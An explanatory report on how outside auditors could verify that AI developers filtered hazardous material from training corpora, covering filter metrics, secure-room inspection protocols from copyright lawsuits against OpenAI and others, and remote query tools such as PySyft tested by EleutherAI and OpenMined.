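# Outside inspection of AI training data and data filters that stay under the developer's control

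## What auditors want to check, and why the data stays with the developer

In an outside inspection of AI training data, someone independent of the developer checks which text the developer used to train a model and which text it left out. Because the data normally stays on the developer's computers, the auditor has to work on those computers, send questions in from elsewhere, or rely on some kind of proof. Inspection for safety purposes is new, and much of it has only been proposed.

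A developer first trains a language model on a pretraining corpus, a large body of text (or images, audio, code). Much of that text comes from the open web, and a small part of it could help someone build, say, a biological weapon. Some developers state that they removed such material before training. The statement matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, but restoring knowledge the model never acquired is harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences available for these models, with the caveat that a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

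### What developers disclose

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it wrote that it had removed harmful material from the pretraining data, above all "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and that for this it had reused the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. Goldman (2025) quoted this sentence in a Fortune article, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, as one of the company's few hints on the subject. OpenAI did not define "hazardous" there or give the number of documents removed or an error rate.

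OpenAI's sentence points to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports that the company screened data with its Moderation API, a service that labels harmful text, and with "safety classifiers". The categories screened included CBRN, hateful content and violence. GPT-4o's data ran to October 2023, whereas gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a corpus weighted towards science and code. A filter that made few mistakes on the older corpus could make more on the newer one, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's sentence whether that happened.

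Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that cut, and found that gpt-oss did no worse on biology than its general ability would predict. The comparison isolates the effect of the halving, so it provides little evidence about the CBRN filter. Even so, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite the result as a case where filtering proved ineffective. In the same passage they complain that model cards often omit how much data developers filtered and how much computing power they used to filter it, which makes precise comparison hard.

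Other developers have been similarly brief. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data but gives no figure for it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open-weight model, covers safety filtering in one paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and it writes that future filtering "will include tailored proactive detection for individual harms". That wording suggests that the company did not screen Beam's corpus with a filter aimed specifically at weapons knowledge.

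Elsewhere in the document, Reflection reports how much data remained after each stage of filtering for well-written, useful web pages. Excluding non-English pages, it started with 111 trillion tokens (word fragments) and had 52.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates, 19.5 trillion after applying simple rules and 9.7 trillion after using classifiers. It also reports how well its quality classifier agreed with a stronger model's judgements: 0.949 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can therefore measure a filter this way and publish the result, but none of these companies did so for hazardous content in the statements above.

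### How a filter works, and how to score one

A data filter is the whole procedure that decides which documents stay out of the corpus. It often works in stages. A stage that takes little compute might use a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document for removal or closer review. A filter classifier, a model that scores documents for hazardous content, then scores each flagged document, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. The filter thus divides the documents into a retained set and a discarded set.

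Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The blocklist flags 20,000 documents, including 900 of the hazardous ones. The other 100 use unusual vocabulary or another language and pass straight through. The classifier scores the 20,000, and the outcome then depends on the threshold:

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 1,500 | 5,000 |
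| Hazardous documents among them | 750 | 880 |
| Precision | 50% | 17.6% |
| Recall | 75% | 88% |
| Hazardous documents left in the retained set | 250 | 120 |
| Residual rate | 0.025% | 0.012% |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flagged. For the filter as a whole, "flagged" means removed. The residual rate is the share of the retained set that is hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but the developer loses thousands of harmless documents, many of them probably good biology.

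A residual rate can look negligible even when a quarter of the hazardous material remains. The number of hazardous documents left also depends on the size of the corpus. Reflection had 97 billion web documents after it removed exact copies, and at the invented rate of 0.025%, a pool of that size would hold about 24 million hazardous ones. A developer would find it easiest to publish the number of documents removed, but neither precision nor recall can be calculated from that number alone. Every entry in the table also depends on someone's decision about what counts as hazardous. A chapter of a virology textbook could be classified either way, and an auditor who draws the line elsewhere will compute different numbers from the same data.

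### Four questions inside one claim

The claim "We filtered hazardous text out of the corpus" contains several assertions, which an auditor has to check separately because each needs different evidence.

| Question | Arrangement that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Was a filter run? | The auditor reads the filter's code, settings and logs, and looks at the discarded set, usually in a secure room |
| Did it catch what it should? | The auditor tests the filter on documents already known to be hazardous or harmless |
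| What remains? | The auditor reads a random sample of the retained set, or searches all of it through a remote query interface |
| Is this the corpus that was used? | The developer fixes a commitment to the data in advance, and cryptographic or hardware proofs tie the training run to it |

A secure room, sometimes called a clean room, is a supervised place, usually at the developer's office, where the auditor works on the developer's machine and takes no data away. A remote query interface runs the auditor's code on the developer's data and returns only approved results. The sample has to be auditor-drawn, which means that the documents are selected by a random procedure the developer cannot steer. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that reveals any later change to the data. The hardware proofs rely on a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden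 from outsiders and can prove which program it ran.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A filter can run exactly as described and still miss most of the material it was meant to remove. An auditor can find a sample of the retained set clean without knowing whether the developer trained on that set or on an earlier, unfiltered copy. OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss addresses the question in the table's top row, and even on that question an outsider has only the company's word.

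### Whether to look at the data at all

Some researchers doubt that training data is the right thing to inspect. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same corpus can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and training settings. An auditor therefore often cannot tell from the data alone how the finished system behaves. For the same reason, Cen and Alur think strict requirements for training data are easy to circumvent. They conclude that every audit should include at least black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and observe its outputs, because the findings are then certain to apply to the system being audited. They still see a use for data audits, which can encourage companies to acquire, clean and document their data well.

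Cen and Alur argue that the hypothesis an audit tests should determine how much further access the auditor needs. They write a requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, and call the system compliant when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The auditor starts by presuming either compliance or noncompliance, and abandons that presumption only if the evidence is strong enough. A developer presumed compliant has no reason to volunteer evidence, while one presumed noncompliant has to supply enough evidence to overturn the presumption. They add that a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one.

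This reasoning favours access to the data when it is applied to a filtering claim. Let *r* be the residual rate and *t* the highest rate that anyone will tolerate. The developer claims that *r* ≤ *t*, and *r* is a property of the corpus, so no amount of questioning the model will reveal it. The auditor's presumption also matters here. Suppose an auditor presumes that the invented corpus above is clean, reads 100 random documents from the retained set at the 0.8 threshold, and finds nothing wrong. A sample of that size will contain no hazardous documents more than 97% of the time, even though the retained set contains 250 of them. If the auditor instead presumes that the corpus is not clean, the developer has to allow a sample large enough to show that *r* is low.

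The o4-mini comparison illustrates how little one can learn about a model's training data from its behaviour. Wallace and colleagues knew that one model's developers had halved several of its biology datasets, yet they could not see the effect in its scores. An outsider with only the scores could hardly have determined whether the datasets had been halved.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built a system, including its data, code, documentation and internal test results. This information helps auditors design better tests and work out where problems may lie, and it lets them trace a problem to its source. Their best evidence comes from datasets that were already public. Researchers who looked through widely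 used collections found hateful and sexual material and child-abuse content that earlier checks had missed. Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors can judge an attempted fix much better when they know its details. This applies to data filters, which are attempted fixes. They also expect developers to have a reason to make choices more carefully if they know someone will examine them.

The two papers disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Cen and Alur mainly ask how a system behaves, and the data is weak evidence of that. The filtering claim is about the data itself, so I think the case for inspecting the data doesn't depend on proof of how the system behaves.

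A developer's claim to have filtered its training data is about the data itself, so auditors have a strong case for inspecting that data.

The model still needs testing, because a clean corpus does not guarantee a safe model. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that a filter rightly approved as harmless.

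### What evaluators get now

Outside evaluators mostly receive a model to test. For example, OpenAI engaged the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio to assess gpt-oss. All the work OpenAI describes tested the model's behaviour, through benchmarks, biological design tasks and manual attempts to draw out harmful answers.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such arrangements into three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, and AL3 means full access and comprehensive information. For training data, minimal information means a list of excluded topics and sources, the dual-use topics the developer left in, and the subjects covered in later training. Substantial information includes an estimate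 of how much dual-use material got past the filters, which is close to the residual rate. Comprehensive information covers the composition of the corpus, the filtering criteria and controlled querying of the data.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have disclosed training data beyond AL1. They relied on public information and say that private arrangements may differ. In their scheme, AL2 is meant to match the current state of the art, but its entry for training data is the same as AL1's. An evaluator could therefore have the best access now available and still not know the residual rate.

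European rules have not closed this gap. Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or a reasonable search turns up no evaluator. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means in practice. They read it as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams training data where this suits the risk and the test method. This leaves developers considerable room to argue that a given test does not require training data.

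Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. Charnock and colleagues add that full disclosure could let competitors copy a company's methods for selecting data, or help adversaries exploit what they learn. Biderman rejects the argument that the datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them, and says her lab's filtering research was partly meant to disprove it.

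None of these reasons rules out inspection on the developer's premises or through its systems. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces where auditors write their tests using mock data, which are invented records in the same format as the real data. The developer then runs the tests on the real data. They also propose secure rooms for visiting auditors, backed by confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. They argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable to that of common existing practices. They are less sure that, without outside legal backing, companies could enforce the rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on their own employees.

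## Inspecting the corpus in a secure room

Developers have already let outsiders search their training data in secure rooms, though for copyright lawsuits rather than safety audits. In these cases, authors, newspapers and record companies try to find out whether a developer trained its models on their work. American courts let each side demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a stage called discovery, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. These are the best-documented inspections of any leading developer's corpus. The two sides argued about them before judges, so the court files show what went wrong.

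### Rules borrowed from source-code review

In lawsuits over software, one side's expert often reads the other side's source code on an isolated computer in a locked room, takes notes and asks for printouts of selected pages. Most protocols for inspecting training data mirror those rules, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The firm counts OpenAI's September 2024 agreement in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a California case brought by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors, among the first protocols to cover only training data. Litigants in other cases have since borrowed it. Futurism described the Tremblay inspection as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view its training data.

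Ten days later, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) approved similar terms for newspapers suing OpenAI. The agreement is public, and its wording still shows its origin in source code inspection. One clause has OpenAI installing software on the "Source Code Computers", although the agreement covers only training data and elsewhere calls the machine the "secured computer".

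The code-review model fits training data badly in one respect, because a training corpus is far larger than a program. Sterne Kessler compares Meta's Facebook app, which has about 100 million lines of code, to Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. An expert can find the relevant part of a program and read it. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 95,000 years to read Llama 3's corpus. Inspectors therefore depend on search software more than code reviewers do, and this causes most of the problems described below.

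### What happens on a visit

Under the Tremblay agreement, the authors' representatives went to OpenAI's San Francisco office. Each had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement, as Advanced Television reported in *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). The New York agreement also requires that OpenAI receive each visitor's name five business days before their first visit. It admits only people allowed to see "attorneys' eyes only" material under the court's confidentiality rules, which normally excludes the clients.

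Visitors then use a computer that OpenAI has prepared. In Tremblay, it had no connection to the internet or any other network, a condition that a magistrate judge adopted along with the rest of the agreement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The slightly looser New York version provides a laptop linked to a host computer that holds the data, and to no unauthorised machine.

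In both cases, a README file lists the directories and explains how OpenAI has laid out the files and how to search them. The newspapers were entitled to this file before their first visit, which gave them a chance to plan. OpenAI also had to supply software good enough for viewing and searching the data. If the newspapers wanted to use their own programs, they had to send OpenAI licensed copies seven days ahead and get its approval, which it could not unreasonably withhold.

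Visitors may not bring phones, cameras, drives or computers into the room. They can take notes by hand or on a separate computer that OpenAI provides, but they may not copy training data into those notes. Under the New York agreement, they may write down statistics such as the number of hits, file sizes and match scores. At the end of the day they copy their notes onto a device while OpenAI supervises. OpenAI's staff may watch the inspection from outside the room, but only to check for unauthorised recording or copying.

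If the newspapers need an excerpt for a court filing, they save it in a folder named "Print Request", with the file path and line numbers. OpenAI has seven business days to hand over a numbered, confidential copy or to object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If it objects, the two sides have to discuss the request, and a judge decides if they can't agree.

Anthropic accepted much the same arrangement in a case brought by Andrea Bartz and other authors. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order* (2025) in that case puts training data and source code under one set of rules. Microsoft's *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) also follows this pattern, with a secured laptop in a secure room. Several differences between the OpenAI and Anthropic terms look minor but affect how much an inspector can get done.

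| | OpenAI, New York (October 2024) | Anthropic, Bartz (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, with a reasonable effort to let searches run around the clock | 9:00 to 5:00 on business days |
| Software supplied | Tools "sufficient for viewing and searching" | Python 3.9 and four named packages for data analysis |
| Inspectors' own software | Seven days ahead, with OpenAI's approval | Five days ahead, unless Anthropic objects |
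| Excerpts | "Reasonable and limited portions", with an answer in seven business days | "Reasonable portions", with an answer in five business days |
| Inspection elsewhere | At a secure location that OpenAI chooses | At a secure location that Anthropic chooses, or off-site for portions of the data if both sides agree |

Anthropic's terms also allow inspectors to run a script that selects excerpts over several days. A safety auditor could use the same provision to draw documents at random, which would be tedious to do by hand.

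### The New York Times "sandbox"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. When the Times asked OpenAI in February 2024 for documents about the use of its articles in training, OpenAI said it would open the pretraining data of the models behind ChatGPT to inspection. The fullest public account of what happened next is a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026 by the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026). It is one side's brief, but it quotes hearing transcripts, letters and court orders.

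At a hearing on September 12, 2024, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it did "not currently have tools to search" the training datasets "efficiently", and that a search would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers could do the searching. Wang asked why that would be more efficient than having OpenAI search, but she ordered the sandbox and told both sides to work out how to equip it for efficient searches.

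In a November 2, 2024 letter to the court, the publishers alleged nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also alleged that OpenAI had refused to install some software they had sent in advance and had shut down searches that were still running.

On November 20 they made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI engineers had erased all of their programs and search results on one of the dedicated virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on larger ones. OpenAI replied, and repeats in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only needed to run the searches again.

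Neither side cites a ruling on who was at fault, but both say the inspectors had to repeat work because of a change to a machine they did not control. The repetition mattered because the searches ran for hours or days on a machine in another city.

The publishers then argued that OpenAI was best placed to search its own data. They say they spent another three months negotiating which searches it would run, and that OpenAI delivered searches for their articles nine months after the September hearing. They also report receiving in June 2025 some datasets from an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe, which appears to be the same delivery.

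### The dispute over Project Giraffe

Project Giraffe dealt with regurgitation, the lawyers' word for a model reproducing text from its training data. The publishers allege that OpenAI built tools for the project to search its training datasets for their articles, and that it had those tools before they sued. On that view, the sandbox was unnecessary from the start. They also allege that at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew of the earlier searches.

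Their main evidence is the testimony that Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, gave on the company's behalf in April 2026. Outsiders can read the accusation in detail, but lawyers blacked out nearly all of the testimony in the public copy of the motion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of the Times's own report, also notes that the public deposition is largely redacted.

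OpenAI denies the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In its formal reply in mid-August, OpenAI argued that it had neither misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material nor violated an order to preserve evidence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The company said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI described its conduct as routine discovery practice and said that the publishers had mischaracterised events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

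The publishers' motion contains earlier and more specific answers from OpenAI. In February 2025 the company wrote that the Giraffe tool, which the publishers had identified, did not work in a way that matched their request. It later told the court that Giraffe's evaluations addressed "a different question", though a closely related one. The two sides could both be partly right, because a company can have searched some datasets for one newspaper's articles without having a fast way to search all its data for any publisher's articles. Whether this was true of OpenAI in September 2024 depends on testimony that the public cannot read.

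Two court rulings address narrower points and don't settle whether the statement about search tools was false. The court found that the objections at Monaco's first deposition had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and it ordered a second deposition. It also denied, without prejudice, a request that OpenAI produce or list Giraffe evaluations dating from after the lawsuits began, so the publishers may ask again.

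In July, Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for further briefs on the sanctions motion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's timeline of the case, with entries up to October 30, 2026, lists no decision on the motion, though OpenAI chose what to include. A decision might reveal little about the corpus anyway, because most of the penalties the publishers want, such as a ban on OpenAI's use of a 20-million-chat sample, concern ChatGPT's conversation records. Their claim for the cost of lawyers' and experts' time is the part that directly concerns the sandbox.

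By September 2026, OpenAI had openly described some of what the publishers were looking for. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the company trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, and that some of those pages contained news articles. OpenAI argues that this use was lawful. The statement does not give the number of articles from any one publisher, a figure that a search of the corpus could provide.

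Whichever side is right about Giraffe, Wang had to choose an arrangement based on OpenAI's description of its own tools, which the publishers could not check. A safety auditor would also have to rely on a developer's description that it could not check. Before agreeing to a secure room, the auditor could ask for a signed list of the developer's search tools, its existing indexes, and any searches the developer has already run for the material in question.

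### What decides whether a room works

Sterne Kessler, citing a January 2025 filing in Tremblay, reports that the authors suing OpenAI cancelled a search for one book in one of its datasets because it was going to take more than six hours, most of a working day in the room. At six hours each, searching for 100 books one at a time would take 25 days of continuous running.

An index is the usual way to speed up slow searches. It records in advance which documents contain each word, so the computer opens only the few that could match a phrase instead of reading every document for each search. Indexing a whole corpus takes a lot of computing and storage, but the developer needs to do it only once. Inspectors can also save time by searching for many phrases in a single pass, if the software in the room allows it.

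The authors in Tremblay eventually got more than inspection in a secure room. They asked for all of English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which would include most full-length books, and objected that handing over the rest would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. According to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the court ordered OpenAI on January 27, 2025 to give the authors' lawyers the complete dataset. The court also kept details such as the dataset's size secret and required a new security plan.

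OpenAI's offer would have suited a safety auditor even less than it suited the authors. A hazardous laboratory protocol may be only a page or two long, so a selection of very long documents would leave out much of what the auditor needs to see.

#### Tools

General search tools work poorly on some kinds of data. When the record company UMG sued Uncharted Labs, the developer of the music generator Udio, a text search would not have found UMG's recordings among audio files. Uncharted Labs let the plaintiffs analyse the training data with Audible Magic, a program that identifies audio content. Sterne Kessler cites this as an example of software that made a search effective.

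The equivalent for a safety audit would be a classifier for hazardous text. The auditor would want to bring one that the developer had not built, because the developer's own filter classifier would tend to miss the same documents a second time. The rules on outside software are therefore important. Under the New York terms, the auditor would have to give OpenAI the classifier a week in advance, and OpenAI could object to it.

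Sterne Kessler also suggests ways to avoid opening the raw data. The developer could compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file's contents, for every work in the dataset. A plaintiff would compute the hash of its own work in the same way and look for a match. This is fast and reveals very little. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the file differs by one character, so a copy of an article with a different headline or an extra line of advertising would not match. The firm's other suggestion, an index of works, avoids this problem if the titles are accurate.

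Both shortcuts require the inspector to know which works to look for. An inspector could use hashes to check for specific hazardous papers if the developer's copies were identical to the inspector's, but hashes would not help find a dangerous document that the inspector had never seen.

#### Which data is in the room

Inspectors can search only what the developer has loaded. In Kadrey v. Meta, another lawsuit brought by authors, the court ordered Meta to turn over additional datasets it had used in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. But it did not make Meta produce the raw data from which it had prepared them. Debevoise reports that the judge thought producing the raw data would be unduly burdensome because the datasets were so large. Sterne Kessler adds that the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used", and that Meta's records of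 its training work helped persuade the court that the plaintiffs did not need some of it.

That limit is sensible when the question is whether a model trained on a certain book. It would undermine an audit of a data filter, because the documents that the filter removed are in the raw data. An auditor who sees only the final datasets can look for hazardous text that got through, but cannot tell how much hazardous text the filter removed or how much useful biology it removed along with it. A safety auditor would have to negotiate specifically for access to the removed documents, and the developer would have to have kept them.

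Inspectors may also miss the right data even when it has been loaded. The publishers in New York spent months demanding a collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI told them it had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers suggest that OpenAI either put it there by accident or buried it. A README that described each dataset's contents and purpose, instead of only the files' layout and format, would have made either less likely.

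#### Time, travel and saved work

The newspapers' lawyers, who had no offices in San Francisco, describe numerous cross-country trips and hundreds of emails and calls with OpenAI. The newspapers want OpenAI to pay for the hours their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox. Large publishers can afford this kind of inspection. The Times had spent more than $28 million on litigation with AI companies by July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. A non-profit with a handful of biosecurity specialists could not inspect the data for each new model this way.

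Some of this expense is avoidable. If searches can run overnight, as the New York agreement allows with prior notice, an expert does not have to wait for them in a hotel. The developer could also easily guard against results being erased again by giving inspectors a storage area with automatic backups and agreeing not to alter the machines during a search without the inspectors' written consent.

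### Known works and kinds of content

A newspaper can bring a list of its own articles to the room and, because it has their exact text, search for distinctive sentences from each one. If it finds an article, it has shown that the dataset contains it. Such a finding can decide a case. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, access to the training data let a court see instances of copying, and Sterne Kessler credits this with leading to a judgment of infringement without a trial on that issue.

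A safety auditor is looking for a kind of content, such as instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, and has no complete list of the documents that contain it. Searching for technical terms has the same weaknesses as a blocklist. No realistic filter catches everything, so finding one hazardous document proves little. The auditor has to estimate what fraction of the documents left after filtering are hazardous.

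The obvious way is to run a classifier over every document, which takes far more computing than a text search. At a hypothetical 10,000 documents a second, the machine in the room would take 112 days to score Reflection's 97 billion web documents. If a blocklist flagged 2% of them, scoring only those would take a little over two days, but the auditor would overlook whatever the blocklist missed.

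Some of the litigation rules suit this work well. An auditor who is allowed to write down hit counts and match scores can use them to make an estimate without taking any of the text out of the room. Auditors need excerpts less than a newspaper does, because the newspaper has to show a judge the copied passages. The auditor mainly needs to read enough documents in the room to judge whether the classifier is scoring them correctly.

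The advance notice is harder to accept. A blocklist or classifier handed over a week early shows the developer what the auditor will look for, and a dishonest developer could delete the matching documents from the copy in the room. Publishers face less of this risk because the developer has a legal duty to preserve evidence, and a court can punish a breach. In a voluntary audit, the developer would need to commit to a fixed version of the data before receiving the auditor's tools.

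Litigants can also go back to the judge when a developer refuses to allow a program or an excerpt. A voluntary auditor has only a contract, so the contract would need to name someone who can settle such disputes quickly, and to let the auditor report any refusal publicly.

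## Sending queries to data the auditor cannot see

An auditor who cannot afford repeated trips to a secure room could write the search at home and ask the developer to run it. Researchers who study US government records at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers already do something similar. They work out an analysis on a secure computer, hand in the code and leave without the results. An employee reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the output.

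OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposed in 2023 that AI auditors do the same without travelling. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for studying private data. Its main tool, PySyft, is a free Python library that lets users submit any Python program the data's owner is willing to run, whereas an ordinary web interface offers a fixed menu of questions.

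### From mock data to an answer

Two chapters of the PySyft tutorial, OpenMined's *Part 3* and OpenMined's *Part 4*, show the procedure from the researcher's side and the data owner's side. For a training corpus, it would go like this:

1. The developer sets up a server and loads the real data and its invented counterpart, the mock data.
2. The auditor logs in and can open the mock data. PySyft gives the auditor no permission to read the real data.
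3. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock data until it runs without errors.
4. The auditor submits the program with a description of its purpose. The submission ties the program to particular datasets and can limit how many times it runs. If the auditor tries to run it on the real data before approval, PySyft returns an error.
5. The developer reads the code, checks that it does what the description promises and looks for anything malicious. The developer then runs it on the mock data and on the real data.
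6. The developer approves the request or asks for changes.
7. The auditor downloads the result.

The fifth step gives the developer a lot of power. In the tutorial, the data owner sees the real result before approving the request, so a developer could see an embarrassing count and refuse the request, citing another reason. An auditor could ask the developer to approve the code before anyone runs it on the real data, and could reserve the right to publish the number of refusals.

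For more security, the developer can keep the real data on a separate machine. OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), a set of example programs, uses two servers. The auditor can reach one, which holds only mock data. The other holds the real data inside the developer's network, and an employee passes approved results from it to the auditor's server.

Mock data works better for tables than for text. An auditor who knows that a table has columns for age and diagnosis can write a sensible analysis of it. The format of a text corpus reveals much less, because the analysis depends on the wording of the documents, including their languages, their abbreviations and any text garbled in conversion from PDF. A program that runs without errors on mock documents can therefore still search the real ones for the wrong words.

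At least one company has used PySyft on live data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the video platform Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their code on mock data, Dailymotion approved it, and the results showed that the platform's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the live data, the company could skip an extensive legal review.

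### A trial on 200,000 documents

EleutherAI and OpenMined tried the procedure on training data in 2024. Bejan and Huebner published the results in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* (October 31, 2024). EleutherAI hosted a non-public dataset of over 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator used PySyft to check whether it contained information on three biological agents. The team chose fairly harmless agents to stand in for dangerous pathogens: *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults.

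Most of the documents came from two collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca. The UK AI Safety Institute supplied the rest, a private set with a lot of material on the three agents. The team therefore knew which documents a search should find and could calculate precision and recall.

The evaluator searched with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This method scores a document by how often it uses the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, the score for a word is

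tf × log(*N* / df),

where tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the corpus and df is the number that contain the word. Suppose 20 documents out of 200,000 contain "subtilis". With natural logarithms, the word has a weight of log(10,000), or about 9.2, and a document that uses it three times scores 27.6. A word that appears in every document has a weight of log(1), which is zero. A page that calls the bacterium by its common name, hay bacillus, also scores zero for "subtilis".

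| Search term | Recall | Precision | Portion of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

OpenMined suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways than the other names. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. For RSV, roughly eight of every nine documents returned were irrelevant, some perhaps because the abbreviation has other meanings, such as the Revised Standard Version of the Bible.

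EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing them, and the evaluator received a summary but no documents. The summary would have misled anyone who did not know the precision, because the RSV query returned about 60 documents (0.03% of 200,000) and only six or seven were about the virus. Bejan and Huebner say that the whole evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents, but the table implies about 140 for the three queries. Either the RSV and influenza results overlapped heavily or the figure of 60 describes a single query.

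The trial achieved its stated purpose of testing the procedure. It is weaker evidence of how well a remote search would work at a large developer. Reflection's pool of 97 billion web documents is almost half a million times as large as the trial's dataset, and EleutherAI was a willing partner with no product to protect. The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had loaded the right data. OpenMined's 2023 proposal acknowledges this weakness in its simplest setup and outlines more elaborate setups that would let an auditor verify the data.

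### What "nothing found" would mean

Suppose an auditor runs a search like these on a filtered corpus and gets no results. If the corpus contains *k* relevant documents and the search finds each one independently with probability *r*, the chance that it misses them all is (1 − *r*)^*k*.

| Relevant documents in the corpus | Chance of finding none, recall 0.57 | Chance of finding none, recall 0.79 |
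|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

An empty result is therefore good evidence that the data does not contain five relevant documents, but poor evidence that it does not contain one. If an auditor initially thinks one document and none are equally likely, an empty search with a recall of 0.57 should lower the chance of one only from 50% to 30%. Even a single detailed protocol could matter, and Bejan and Huebner stress recall because large models can learn from a few loosely related documents.

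The table is also too optimistic, because misses tend to come in groups. If a thousand documents describe a pathogen in Russian, a search for its English name will probably miss nearly all of them, even if its recall on English text is high. The missed product and reagent pages suggest the same pattern on a small scale.

Even the recall figures are rough because, judging from the results, the dataset contained only about ten relevant documents on RSV. If the search found six of ten, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 31% to 83%.

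In a real audit, nobody would have a list of the hazardous documents that remain, so the auditor could not measure recall on the developer's data. Bejan and Huebner conclude that auditors have to test a search on their own labelled documents before they submit it. The result will apply to the developer's data only to the extent that the auditor's documents resemble the developer's.

### What each kind of search misses

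The evaluator in the trial could have submitted a different program, since PySyft accepts any Python code. Researchers have built much better search tools for open corpora, and an auditor could ask a developer to install tools like these.
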